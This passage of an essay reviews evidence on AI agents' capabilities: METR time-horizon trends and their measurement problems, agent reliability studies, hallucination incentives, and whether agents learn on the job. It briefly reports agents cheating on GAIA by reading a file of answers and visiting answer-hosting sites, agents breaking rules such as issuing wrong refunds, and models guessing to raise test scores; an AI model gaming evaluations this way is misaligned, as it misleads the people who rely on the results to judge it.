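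Such differences flatten the curve even if Ord is right about each task. Suppose an agent faces two equally common kinds of work, and its success rate halves every 30 minutes of task length on one and every 10 hours on the other. Its overall 50% horizon is about 97 minutes, from which the constant-rate formula predicts an 80% horizon of 31 minutes. The actual 80% horizon is 20 minutes, because the agent already fails many of the harder tasks at that length. Beyond the 50% horizon, its success on the easier kind keeps the overall rate above the formula's prediction.

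The gap between 25 and 44 minutes is weak evidence by itself. The original confidence interval for GPT-5's 50% horizon ran from 68 to 281 minutes, which would put Ord's prediction anywhere from 22 to 90 minutes. METR also explains in *Time horizon limitations* (2026) that the 50% and 80% horizons aren't separate measurements. Both come from one curve with two adjustable numbers, which can't fit short and long tasks separately. The repeated attempts don't depend on the curve, so they are better evidence that the tasks differ.

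### How good the human times are

Every time horizon depends on how accurately METR knows the length of its tasks. In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (2025), abstractapplic, who wrote tasks for METR, points out that METR's data listed the easy version of one task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. abstractapplic also explains that averaging only successful attempts can mislead. If some people would need 100 hours for a task but give up long before that, the average includes only the people who finished faster.

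*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026) reanalysed the horizons to account for failed attempts, tasks that only a few people tried, and tasks whose length somebody had guessed. Counting the failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's task times were all too long or all too short by as much as individual people typically differ, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a true horizon of 10 hours might appear as 4 hours or 23.

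The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies all human times by the same amount raises or lowers the whole trend line without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, and ErnestScribbler could not rule one out. For example, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people. The recorded times for long tasks would then be too short, and horizons would be growing faster than METR estimates.

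People also fail more often on longer tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore estimates the length of the longest task on which a model is more reliable than the people METR hired. That length doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. But a contractor may abandon a task because it is tedious or the pay isn't worth the effort, so this measure could understate human ability.

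Human time also may not track difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. A model that could do 3-minute tasks was therefore close to doing 30-minute ones, but going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a tenfold increase, took much more improvement.

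Models passed through this easy stretch in 2023 and 2024, which probably exaggerates their progress in those years but can't explain the growth since. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months apart, the horizon rose from 60 minutes to 320. This growth was all above the easy stretch and implies a doubling time of about 3.7 months, though that figure is rough because both estimates are uncertain.

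### Too few long tasks

Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks in January 2026 took people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. The sample was also small in 2025, when the best models had horizons of one to four hours and METR had only 14 tasks in that range, according to *How to game the METR plot*. The topics of the tasks were public, so a company could raise its score by training on similar material, perhaps without intending to. A reply to the post accepted that individual measurements were noisy but defended the trend, which rested on six years of results and similar patterns in other data.

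Long tasks are scarce because of their cost. In a reply to abstractapplic, Thomas Kwa of METR said that the team had spent over $150,000 and made only as many tasks as it needed for acceptable error bars. A task of several weeks costs far more than one of an hour, and METR needs several people to finish it to get a meaningful average. The November update added longer tasks but didn't solve this, since its human times are mostly estimates. "About a working week" is therefore much less certain than GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes.

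### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Agents did worse on its messier tasks, and worse still when METR graded their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. Many readers ignore these limits, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people sharing METR's chart as evidence that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the difference using figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the horizon on real tasks was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Naam then used the same models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate the horizons that METR's chart would imply. These were about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, or 33 and 41 times as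 long as the horizons on real tasks.

Part of this gap could come from how the comparison was made. If Wiblin is right about familiarity, someone who knows a project might need only a tenth of the time an outsider would, so the same work would look shorter if the companies based task lengths on their own staff. Some of the tasks may also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If a fifth of employees' requests were impossible, even a perfect agent could complete at most 80% of them.

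Neither explanation accounts well for how slowly the horizon grew. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. A fixed share of impossible tasks, or a fixed advantage for insiders, would lower the horizon without slowing its growth. Employees may have given the models harder work as the models improved, which would hide some of the progress. Four months is also a short period. But if growth remains slower than predicted, progress on tidy tasks is only partly carrying over to real work.

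### Other kinds of work

METR has also estimated horizons in fields outside software, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. It expects the horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

If AI agents' horizons in another field are shorter than in software but double just as fast, that field is only delayed. For example, if its horizons are a hundredth as long and also double every 3.6 months, it is about two years behind software. If they instead double every two years, it is more than 13 years behind, and the gap is growing. The doubling times therefore matter more than the horizons in deciding whether other fields face a barrier.

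In a comment on the Transformer article, its writer argued that these results do not independently confirm METR's trend. Annotators guessed many of the human times, the tasks are similarly unrealistic, and AI companies train heavily for all of the tests involved. The same errors could therefore produce the same pattern across all the tests.

Evidence of recent acceleration also comes mainly from programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in those two fields. A fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models had to solve without tools, showed no acceleration, but it had too little early data to be very informative. These results fit the view that growth continues on tasks with easily checked answers and is weaker elsewhere, but nobody has yet measured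 time horizons in other fields as carefully as METR has in software.

### What a slowdown or a widening gap would show

In Ord's model, the horizon is inversely proportional to the failure rate, which is the number of fatal mistakes an agent makes per hour of human work. A horizon doubling time of 3.6 months therefore means that the failure rate halves in the same period. If the failure rate stopped falling, horizons would level off, as LeCun's argument about errors implies.

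A slowdown would be weaker evidence of a barrier in principle than horizons that hardly grew for a year or two while companies kept increasing their spending. If horizons went back to tripling each year, they would still double about every seven and a half months, and the limit on reinforcement learning budgets would be enough to explain the change. METR would also need many tasks that are much too hard for the agents, with measurements of how long they take humans, because a test that runs out of hard tasks can produce a false plateau or hide a real one.

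The existing data can't show whether a slowdown is coming. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable growth models to METR's results. All four fit the past results about equally well but give very different forecasts. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months from a 40-hour week, they would reach a working month in about mid-2027. At the older rate, they would reach it in early 2028.

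A widening gap between the 50% and 80% horizons would mean that agents were learning to do longer tasks while still failing some shorter ones, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor expect when capability improves faster than reliability. The 50% horizon was 4.6 times the 80% horizon for o3 and 5.5 times for GPT-5, but given the uncertainty, that difference is far too small to show that the gap is widening. METR describes the trends in the two horizons as very similar.

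METR's curve could also widen the gap artificially. When an agent improves only on long tasks, the whole curve flattens, and the agent's 80% horizon can fall even though it does no worse on any short task. A better test would track success on short tasks alone, with enough attempts at each to find the ones that agents keep failing.

Time horizons at high reliability are even harder to estimate. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. For GPT-5, extending METR's curve gives a 99% horizon of about 30 seconds, while assuming a constant failure rate gives two minutes.

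## Whether agents are reliable enough to work unsupervised

An agent with a high average success rate can still be a poor choice for work that nobody checks, because its user may not know which tasks it will fail. By mid-2026, the best agents in a Princeton study completed about 80% of their tasks. They followed rules and estimated their own success rates much better than agents from 2024, but their results still often changed from one attempt to the next. The evidence mostly points to a shortfall in reliability, which is large for jobs that allow few mistakes.

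### Why average success hides reliability

Suppose two agents each attempt the same 100 tasks repeatedly. A steady agent always completes the same 80 and fails the other 20. An erratic agent has an 80% chance of completing any task on each attempt. Both average 80%, but a company can learn which 20 tasks not to give the steady agent, while the erratic one might fail at any task.

Repeated attempts reveal the difference. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. Another measure, outcome consistency, uses the share *p* of attempts at a task that succeed. It is the average over all tasks of

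(2*p* − 1)²

This is 1 for a task the agent always completes or always fails, and 0 for a task it completes half the time.

| Measure | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 0.80 | 0.9997 |
| pass^5 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

The erratic agent is better when somebody can pick out a successful attempt, as with code that has tests, but much worse when every attempt counts, as when an agent answers customers. METR's 80% time horizon would not distinguish the two agents, because it is also based on average success.

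In June 2024, Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents, released τ-bench, a test that has agents attempt each task repeatedly. Early agents that used models such as GPT-4 completed fewer than half of the tasks, and only about a quarter when they had to succeed eight times in a row. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would succeed eight times in a row on only 0.4% of them (0.5⁸), so the early agents must have been steady on some tasks and erratic on others.

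### The Princeton study

Conditions also vary in real use. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) gives the example of an AI travel agent. A company that deploys one needs to know how many of 1,000 bookings will succeed when customers word the same request differently and the booking software sometimes fails.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to measure this. The team includes Narayanan, who with Kapoor had argued that capability improves faster than reliability. They took four aspects of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

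- Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result, takes similar actions and uses similar resources each time it attempts a task.
- Robustness is how much of its success survives when tools fail, data formats change or users reword their requests.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety is how often it breaks rules, and how much harm this could do.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. One test was GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require browsing the web, working with files and reasoning in several steps. The other was the airline part of τ-bench, where agents change bookings and issue refunds for simulated customers. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

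Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers then had GPT-4o reword the instructions in five ways, with typos and abbreviations, and ran the tasks again. In further runs they made tool calls fail at random, or changed details such as date formats and field names. After each task they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also checked the records for broken rules.

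Some agents found ways to cheat. A file they could access contained the GAIA answers, and agents often went straight to websites that host those answers. The researchers closed these loopholes before publishing the final results.

### What improved and what did not

The table compares an early model, Claude 3 Haiku, with two recent ones, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. The scores come from the τ-bench and GAIA pages of Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. GPT-5.2 ran without extended reasoning for these scores. The three robustness rows show the share of its normal success that each agent kept.

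| Measure | Claude 3 Haiku, τ-bench | GPT-5.2, τ-bench | GPT-5.5, τ-bench | Claude 3 Haiku, GAIA | GPT-5.2, GAIA | GPT-5.5, GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average success | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% | 12.9% | 33.2% | 62.8% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Telling successes from failures | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
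| Robustness to tool failures | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to changed formats | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Robustness to rewording | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Runs with no broken rule | 36% | 95% | 94% | 99% | 100% | 99% |

Calibration improved most clearly. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. On τ-bench, the average gap between confidence and success shrank from 67 percentage points for Claude 3 Haiku to 11 for GPT-5.5. Agents also broke far fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

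A well-calibrated agent may still be unable to tell its successes from its failures. If it reports 80% confidence every time and succeeds 80% of the time, its calibration is perfect, but its user learns nothing about which results to check. The fourth row of the table measures this ability as the chance that an agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Newer models did better on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where the most accurate model scored only 0.57.

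GPT-5.5's outcome consistency of 0.60 on GAIA is low. An agent that ran each task five times would get that score if half of its tasks came out the same way every time, a quarter split four to one, and a quarter split three to two. Agents usually chose similar kinds of action on each run but took them in a different order.

Claude 3 Haiku had a higher outcome consistency than GPT-5.5 on GAIA mainly because it failed most questions every time. An agent with average success *a* can't have an outcome consistency below (2*a* − 1)², which is 0.55 for Claude 3 Haiku but only 0.07 for GPT-5.5. This makes comparisons between weak and strong models misleading. Comparing GPT-5.5 with other strong models is more informative. The four most accurate models on GAIA, which answered 69% to 79% of the questions correctly, all scored 0.83 or 0.84 for consistency, so GPT-5.5 was unusually inconsistent for a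 strong model.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability. Across both tests, the average success rate was 17% for the least accurate model and 80% for the most accurate, while their overall reliability scores were 0.69 and 0.85. But the two measures aren't equivalent, partly because an agent earns reliability points for failing consistently. If we compare how far each score is from perfect, reliability still lagged, but by less than the raw scores suggest, since its shortfall fell by about half and the shortfall in accuracy by about three-quarters.

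### Why rewording did more damage than broken tools

Across the 15 models, rewording the GAIA questions reduced agents' success by an average of 18% of its normal level, while tool failures reduced it by 3% and changed formats by 2%. This is surprising because a person would hardly notice the rewording. For example, one question asked for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located, and a reworded version ended with "latest census pls".

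Most of the newer models handled rewording well on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's short list of possible actions limits the damage from a misreading. On GAIA, a slightly different reading can lead an agent to run a different web search, and later steps then build on the misunderstanding.

The test of tool failures was gentler than it sounds. The software made 20% of calls fail, but it then retried each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. The share of calls that failed for good was therefore only

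0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 2%

Agents never had to deal with most of the faults, yet GPT-5.2's success rate on GAIA was still 38% lower than normal in this test. The rewording test may have been too harsh, because GPT-4o could have dropped a detail that the agent needed. The only filter the researchers describe removed formatting debris and very short texts. Agents are probably sensitive to wording, but these results don't show that they cope well with broken tools.

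### Whether better agents will become reliable anyway

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability should be measured separately from capability, despite the objection that a capable enough agent will also be reliable. They reply that this is true only of an agent that always succeeds, which is perfectly consistent and can be perfectly calibrated by always reporting full confidence. Current agents are far from that point, and researchers keep writing harder tests as agents improve.

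An agent's average success rate guarantees reliability only when it is very high. If attempts are independent, an agent that averages 99% must have a pass^5 (the chance of succeeding on all five attempts at a task, averaged across tasks) of at least 95%. At an average of 80%, pass^5 can be anywhere from 33% to 80%.

*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) provides data on what happens before that point. Lee analysed 22 models on Toolathlon, a set of 108 tasks that use 32 applications, such as calendars, spreadsheets and online shops. Each model attempted each task three times. The last column below covers only the tasks a model solved at least once, and gives the share of them that it also failed at least once.

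| Model | Average success | pass@3 | pass^3 | Solved only sometimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 43.5% | 57.4% | 30.6% | 47% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.3% | 43.5% | 22.2% | 49% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 18.9% | 33.0% | 5.7% | 83% |
| o3 | 18.6% | 26.8% | 10.3% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.5% | 7.6% | 0% | 100% |

Stronger models were generally more consistent, as we would expect of a shortfall. But o3 was nearly twice as likely as Grok 4 Fast to succeed three times in a row, although their average success was almost the same. Even Claude 4.5 Opus, the best model, was unreliable on almost half of the tasks it could solve.

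Newer models aren't always better at a particular job. Toloka's *gpt 5.6 got smarter then it kept acting* compares GPT-5.5 with two versions of GPT-5.6 on 711 tasks in which an agent had to consult records, follow a policy and leave a database in exactly the right state. Over five runs per task, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate was about 4 percentage points lower than GPT-5.5's, and GPT-5.6 Terra's was 7 to 9 points lower. These averages don't measure consistency, but a company that had tested GPT-5.5 could not have assumed that its successor would do the job as well.

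The Princeton study is also a narrow basis for predictions. It used two tests with one scaffold for each, and did not include specialised scaffolds such as Claude Code. Where possible, the researchers turned off random token selection, which may have made agents look more consistent than they are in normal use. Using only five runs also inflates the scores of erratic agents. The erratic agent in the earlier example would score about 0.49 on average instead of 0.36, because results from a few attempts are often more lopsided than the true odds.

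### Why agents fail tasks they can solve

Lee tried to explain why the same model succeeds at a task on one attempt and fails on another. Among all pairs of a model and a task, the model succeeded on all three attempts in 12.5%, failed all three in 65% and had mixed results in 22.5%. Neither the model's ability nor the task's difficulty can explain why results differ within a pair, because both stay the same across attempts.

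His explanation is "canonical path deviation". For each task, he listed the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs by other companies' models. He then measured how closely each run's own set of tools matched that list:

overlap = tools in both sets / tools in either set

If the list has three tools and an agent uses those three and one other, the overlap is 3/4.

In mixed pairs, successful runs had an overlap 0.06 higher on average than failed ones. One task required an agent to fetch some data and write a file. A successful run took six steps. A failed run by the same model made the same first five calls, then fetched a web page in a different format, made 32 more calls to tools outside the list, and never wrote the file.

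Successful and failed runs usually diverged late. Lee found no clear gap between them in the first half of a run, a small one after three-quarters and a larger one at the end. A call to a tool outside the list also raised the chance that the next call would be outside it by 23 percentage points. He concludes that agents drift off course gradually and that each deviation makes another more likely. This resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found, where earlier mistakes led to new ones more often.

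The evidence that drift causes failure is weaker than Lee suggests. An agent that is already failing often tries unusual tools, so the deviation could be a symptom of failure. The gap's late appearance fits this explanation at least as well as Lee's. Lee acknowledges that something else about a run could cause both the deviation and the failure. The effect is also small, since a 0.06 increase in overlap goes with an increase of only about 5 percentage points in the chance of success.

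Lee estimates that if a monitor restarted the third of runs with the lowest overlap three-quarters of the way through, it could raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. He has not tried this. His estimate assumes that restarted runs would match the overlap of successful runs, but an ordinary new attempt at a mixed task succeeds about 49% of the time, so the real gain might be about half as large. As a better test, he proposes splitting runs at the three-quarter point, steering one copy back towards the usual tools and leaving the other alone.

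### Invented facts

Language models also fail unpredictably by inventing facts, which researchers call hallucination. Marcus thinks this happens because models learn how people use words without learning the ideas behind them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a more ordinary explanation based on statistics and how models are graded.

Some facts, such as a little-known person's birthday, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once in the training data, Kalai and colleagues expect a model trained only to predict text to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The model could avoid these errors by saying it doesn't know. But most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I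 don't know", so developers who train for high scores end up with models that guess.

The authors suggest stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and taking away *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. A model that is right with probability *p* then gains from guessing only if

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) > 0

which simplifies to *p* > *t*. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points, and with 90% it costs nine.

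Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience that penalises wrong answers. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 12 points higher on the test's index than Opus 4.6, mainly by inventing fewer answers rather than knowing more.

The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong guesses among the questions a model does not answer correctly. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 50% gives false answers to 20% of all questions, not 50%.

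The rate doesn't measure knowledge, since a model that refused every question would score zero, the best possible score. It also covers only recall of facts, so an agent that can look things up may guess less often.

The change from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 suggests that developers can reduce guessing without giving a model much more knowledge. This fits Kalai and colleagues' explanation, although one pair of models is weak evidence. It doesn't refute Marcus's argument, because a model can learn to decline more questions without understanding them any better.

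### How reliable a job requires an agent to be

How reliable an agent must be depends on whether someone checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues contrast assistants, whose work a person reviews, with agents that act alone. A coding assistant that fails one time in ten can still be useful because a programmer checks its suggestions, but the same failure rate would be unacceptable in an agent that issues refunds without review. Aviation authorities set a much stricter standard, aiming for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

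An agent that can recognise its likely failures needs less supervision. Suppose it fails 100 of 1,000 tasks. If it flags 80 of those failures, along with 100 of its successes, a person has to check only 180 results. The other 820 contain 20 failures, so the error rate in unchecked work falls from 10% to 2.4%. This is why it matters that agents have not become better at telling their successes from their failures on GAIA, even though their calibration has improved.

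A company also has to show that an agent is reliable enough. If the true failure rate is *f*, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than *f*, a tester needs enough flawless trials to bring this chance down to 5%:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *f*) ≈ 3 / *f*

| Required success rate | Flawless trials needed | Time at 100 trials a day |
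|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | less than a day |
| 99% | 299 | 3 days |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 1 month |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | 10 months |
| 99.999% | 299,572 | 8 years |

Demonstrating 99% reliability takes 299 trials with no failures, or 473 if there is one failure. By the same formula, demonstrating the aviation standard would take about three billion hours, or more than 340,000 years, without a catastrophic failure. Aviation engineers can't rely on trials of the whole system alone, so they also analyse how each part can fail. Nobody yet knows how to do this for a language model.

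The existing tests are much too small to show that an agent is 99% reliable. Even if an agent had passed all five attempts at each of 26 τ-bench tasks, those 130 trials would support a success rate of only about 98%, and only on those 26 tasks. Repeated attempts at one task reveal little about other tasks. If each task counts once, a perfect result supports a success rate of about 89% on similar tasks.

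The trials must also resemble the job, including how customers phrase their requests, and a company has to repeat the trials when it switches to a new model. Such testing is practical for refunds, where a program can check thousands of results. It is much harder for projects that would take a person a week, because 299 such projects add up to almost six years of work.

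## Whether models can learn on the job

An employee who gets a refund wrong can learn from the correction, but a language model starts its next session with the same weights. Patel thinks the ability to learn on the job is the main thing missing from current AI. In mid-2026, agents hardly improved when they practised an unfamiliar board game. By late 2026, the best ones improved almost as much as people did, using only written notes and the text in their context windows. It is still unclear whether notes and long contexts can replace months of experience in a job.

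### Why a model's weights stay fixed

A company could keep training its model on everything the model does. Companies normally don't, partly because many customers share one set of weights. Information from one customer could leak to another, and a malicious user could train the model to behave badly. The company would also have to keep repeating its safety tests.

Another reason is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages old skills. A network stores all its skills in the same weights, and training on new examples adjusts those weights to reduce errors on those examples alone. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated the problem in 1989 with a small network that had learned to add one to other numbers. When they trained it to add two, it quickly lost the ability to add one. Mixing old examples in with the new ones limits the damage but makes each update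 require more computation. Developers can also freeze the original weights and train a small set of extra ones, but this leaves less room for new skills.

Most deployed systems therefore rely on substitutes:

| Substitute | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Long context | The scaffold keeps earlier work in the context window | The window fills up |
| Written notes | The agent saves lessons in files and reads them later | It may save the wrong things or fail to apply them |
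| Retrieval | A search program finds stored passages and adds them to the context | The search can miss a passage that is relevant but worded differently |
| Further training | The developer occasionally trains the model on examples from the job | It needs many good examples and can cause forgetting |

A long context alone is unlikely to hold everything an employee learns. If someone reads and hears 50,000 words each working day, six months of work comes to about eight million tokens, or eight times what a million-token window can hold. When the window fills, scaffolds often replace older text with a summary, which is called compaction. The agent then depends on what the summary and its notes preserved.

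### Recall, improvement and lasting skill

Tests of "memory" or "learning" can measure quite different abilities, and a model with fixed weights has some way to pass each kind.

| Ability | Example | Tests | How a model with fixed weights could pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling earlier facts | A user mentions an allergy in March and asks for a recipe in June | LongMemEval, LoCoMo | Search the old conversations |
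| Improving within one long task | An agent plays a game better on its tenth attempt than on its first | EdgeBench, Earthborne Rangers | Keep feedback and lessons in its context or notes |
| Keeping a skill for later tasks | An agent learns a company's software on one project and works faster on the next | Tests of weight updates, such as those for Self-Adapting Language Models | Read its notes from the earlier project |

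LongMemEval has 500 questions about long chat histories. Some are about facts that changed later, and some cannot be answered from the history. LoCoMo uses conversations spread over as many as 35 sessions, but they average only about 9,000 tokens. A current model can read such a conversation all at once, so a high score may only reflect good reading. Neither test measures whether the model does a job better because of what it remembers.

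Self-Adapting Language Models, a method that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in 2025, changes the model's weights. The model reads a passage, writes its own training material about it and trains on that. The researchers rewarded the model for material that helped it answer questions about the passage without seeing it. Accuracy on these questions rose from about 33% to 47%. But as the model learned new passages, it got worse at answering questions about earlier ones, so the method did not solve catastrophic forgetting. The model was also far smaller than the leading ones.

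### A day of work with feedback

ByteDance Seed, the AI research group of TikTok's parent company, built *EdgeBench* (2026) to measure how agents improve over at least 12 hours of work. Its 134 tasks cover science, software, optimisation, professional work, formal mathematics and games. The researchers chose tasks on which no current agent could reach the top score, and they estimate that human experts spent an average of 57 hours on each. Most of the mathematics tasks are new, and the games differ on every run, so agents can't rely on remembered solutions.

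An agent can run its own tests as often as it likes. It can also submit its work to a separate judge, which scores the work on hidden cases or criteria and returns feedback. In one task, an agent using GPT-5.5 had to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. It submitted 224 versions, but only 27 raised its best score by at least 0.1 points. The largest gain came after feedback that its reconstruction of the source's motion was the weakest part. Overall, its best score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 out of 100.

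Five models attempted every task three times. The table gives their average best score so far:

| Model | After 2 hours | After 6 hours | After 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 48.1 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 44.5 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 36.5 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 32.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 29.0 | 31.0 |

Progress on single tasks was irregular, with long plateaus and sudden jumps, but the averages followed a smooth curve:

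*S*(*t*) = *S*ₘₐₓ / (1 + (*t*ₘᵢ𝒹 / *t*)^β)

Here *S*(*t*) is the best score after *t* hours, *S*ₘₐₓ is the ceiling, *t*ₘᵢ𝒹 is the time taken to reach half the ceiling, and β sets how steeply the score rises. The researchers call this a scaling law. A curve fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the scores for the rest of the 12 hours to within about a point. Other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well, so the data do not show that this formula is the right one.

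The flattening of the curve matters more for learning on the job. The three scores for Claude Opus 4.8 in the table imply a ceiling of about 55, and the agent reached half of that in under an hour. On that curve, another 12 hours would add only about two points. The ceiling describes these tasks over this period and is not a permanent limit, but employers expect people to keep improving for much longer than a day.

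A best score can also rise through luck, because more attempts give more chances of a good one. To check this, the researchers compared two ways of giving Opus 4.8 the same 12 hours on 17 tasks. One continuous run scored 43.0 on average, while the best of six separate two-hour runs, each starting from nothing, scored 36.1, so luck doesn't explain the whole improvement.

But the continuous run kept its unfinished program as well as its notes and feedback. An agent with a half-built program is closer to finishing even if it has learned nothing. Deleting the program and keeping only the notes and feedback would show how much of the 6.9-point advantage came from learning.

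Prior knowledge is harder to rule out. The researchers picked 18 tasks on which different models had similar first scores, then measured how much each model's score rose in two hours. GPT-5.5 gained about eight times as much as GPT-5-Codex, which came out 221 days earlier. Across the leading models, the gain doubled about every three months. A larger share of the newer models' submissions were also improvements, so their larger gains did not come simply from making more submissions.

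Models with similar first scores may still differ in what they know. A model may know useful techniques that it applies only after a rough first attempt, and a stronger programmer will make better use of the same feedback. The doubling probably combines faster learning with greater general ability. EdgeBench has no learning curves for people, only estimates of how long experts took, so it can't be used to tell whether agents learn faster or slower than people.

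### Practising an unfamiliar board game

Epoch AI compared agents with people on a single game, Earthborne Rangers, in which a player explores a wilderness, builds a deck of cards and uses it to overcome obstacles. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) explains that the game is obscure enough that models have little information about it, and that it needs little spatial reasoning, so poor vision should not hold them back. The test covers the first five days of the game's campaign, which take a person two to four hours to play.

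Under the current rules in Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, an agent plays ten times, and its score is the better of its last two playthroughs. It can use the first eight to explore. It has to discover the 21 objectives for itself. It gets the rulebook, a card look-up tool and a directory for notes, but no strategy advice.

In July 2026, leading models did not improve over 30 playthroughs. Newer models scored somewhat higher than older ones, but only because they started higher. The models also tried few types of deck, although the choice of deck can double the maximum score.

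Their main tactical weakness was fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck. A day in the game ends when the deck runs out. If fatigue removes *f* cards per round, a day lasts about 24 / (1 + *f*) rounds, a formula that fits all of Epoch AI's figures:

| Player | Cards lost to fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
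| Expert human | 0.6 | 15 |

Epoch AI then recruited 15 people from its researchers' contacts to play under similar conditions. Two dropped out. The others could play for up to 60 hours at $30 an hour, with a bonus for achieving at least 10 of the 21 objectives, a level Epoch AI labelled "better than AI". The best participant achieved all 21.

To separate learning from prior knowledge, Epoch AI compares each model's result after ten playthroughs with its result in a separate run of only two playthroughs, where it must score as highly as it can immediately. Anything the model knew beforehand should help in both runs, so the difference measures what it gained from practice. This is a stronger control than matching first scores because it compares each model with itself.

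In July, models achieved about as many objectives with ten playthroughs as with two, or fewer. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more with ten than with two in one version of the test, and other leading models achieved two or three more. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs.

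The human gains are not strictly comparable to the models' gains. Researchers can't reset a person's memory, so Epoch AI measures improvement as a participant's score in the last two playthroughs minus their score in the first two. Participants knew that the early games would not count, which may have lowered their first scores and made their improvement look larger. If so, the models are even closer to human learning than Ou's title suggests. However, the sample is small and unusual, with only 13 people from the researchers' networks.

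High scores do not always come from broad learning. GPT-6 Astra achieved all 21 objectives in over half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page. The best human had used the same card. Epoch AI banned the card in September because it let players skip much of the strategy that the test was supposed to measure. Discovering the card's power is learning, but it is little evidence of whether an agent can pick up the many small skills that a job requires. Newer models have averaged above the human median, and some of their runs have matched the best people.

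### Why GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage

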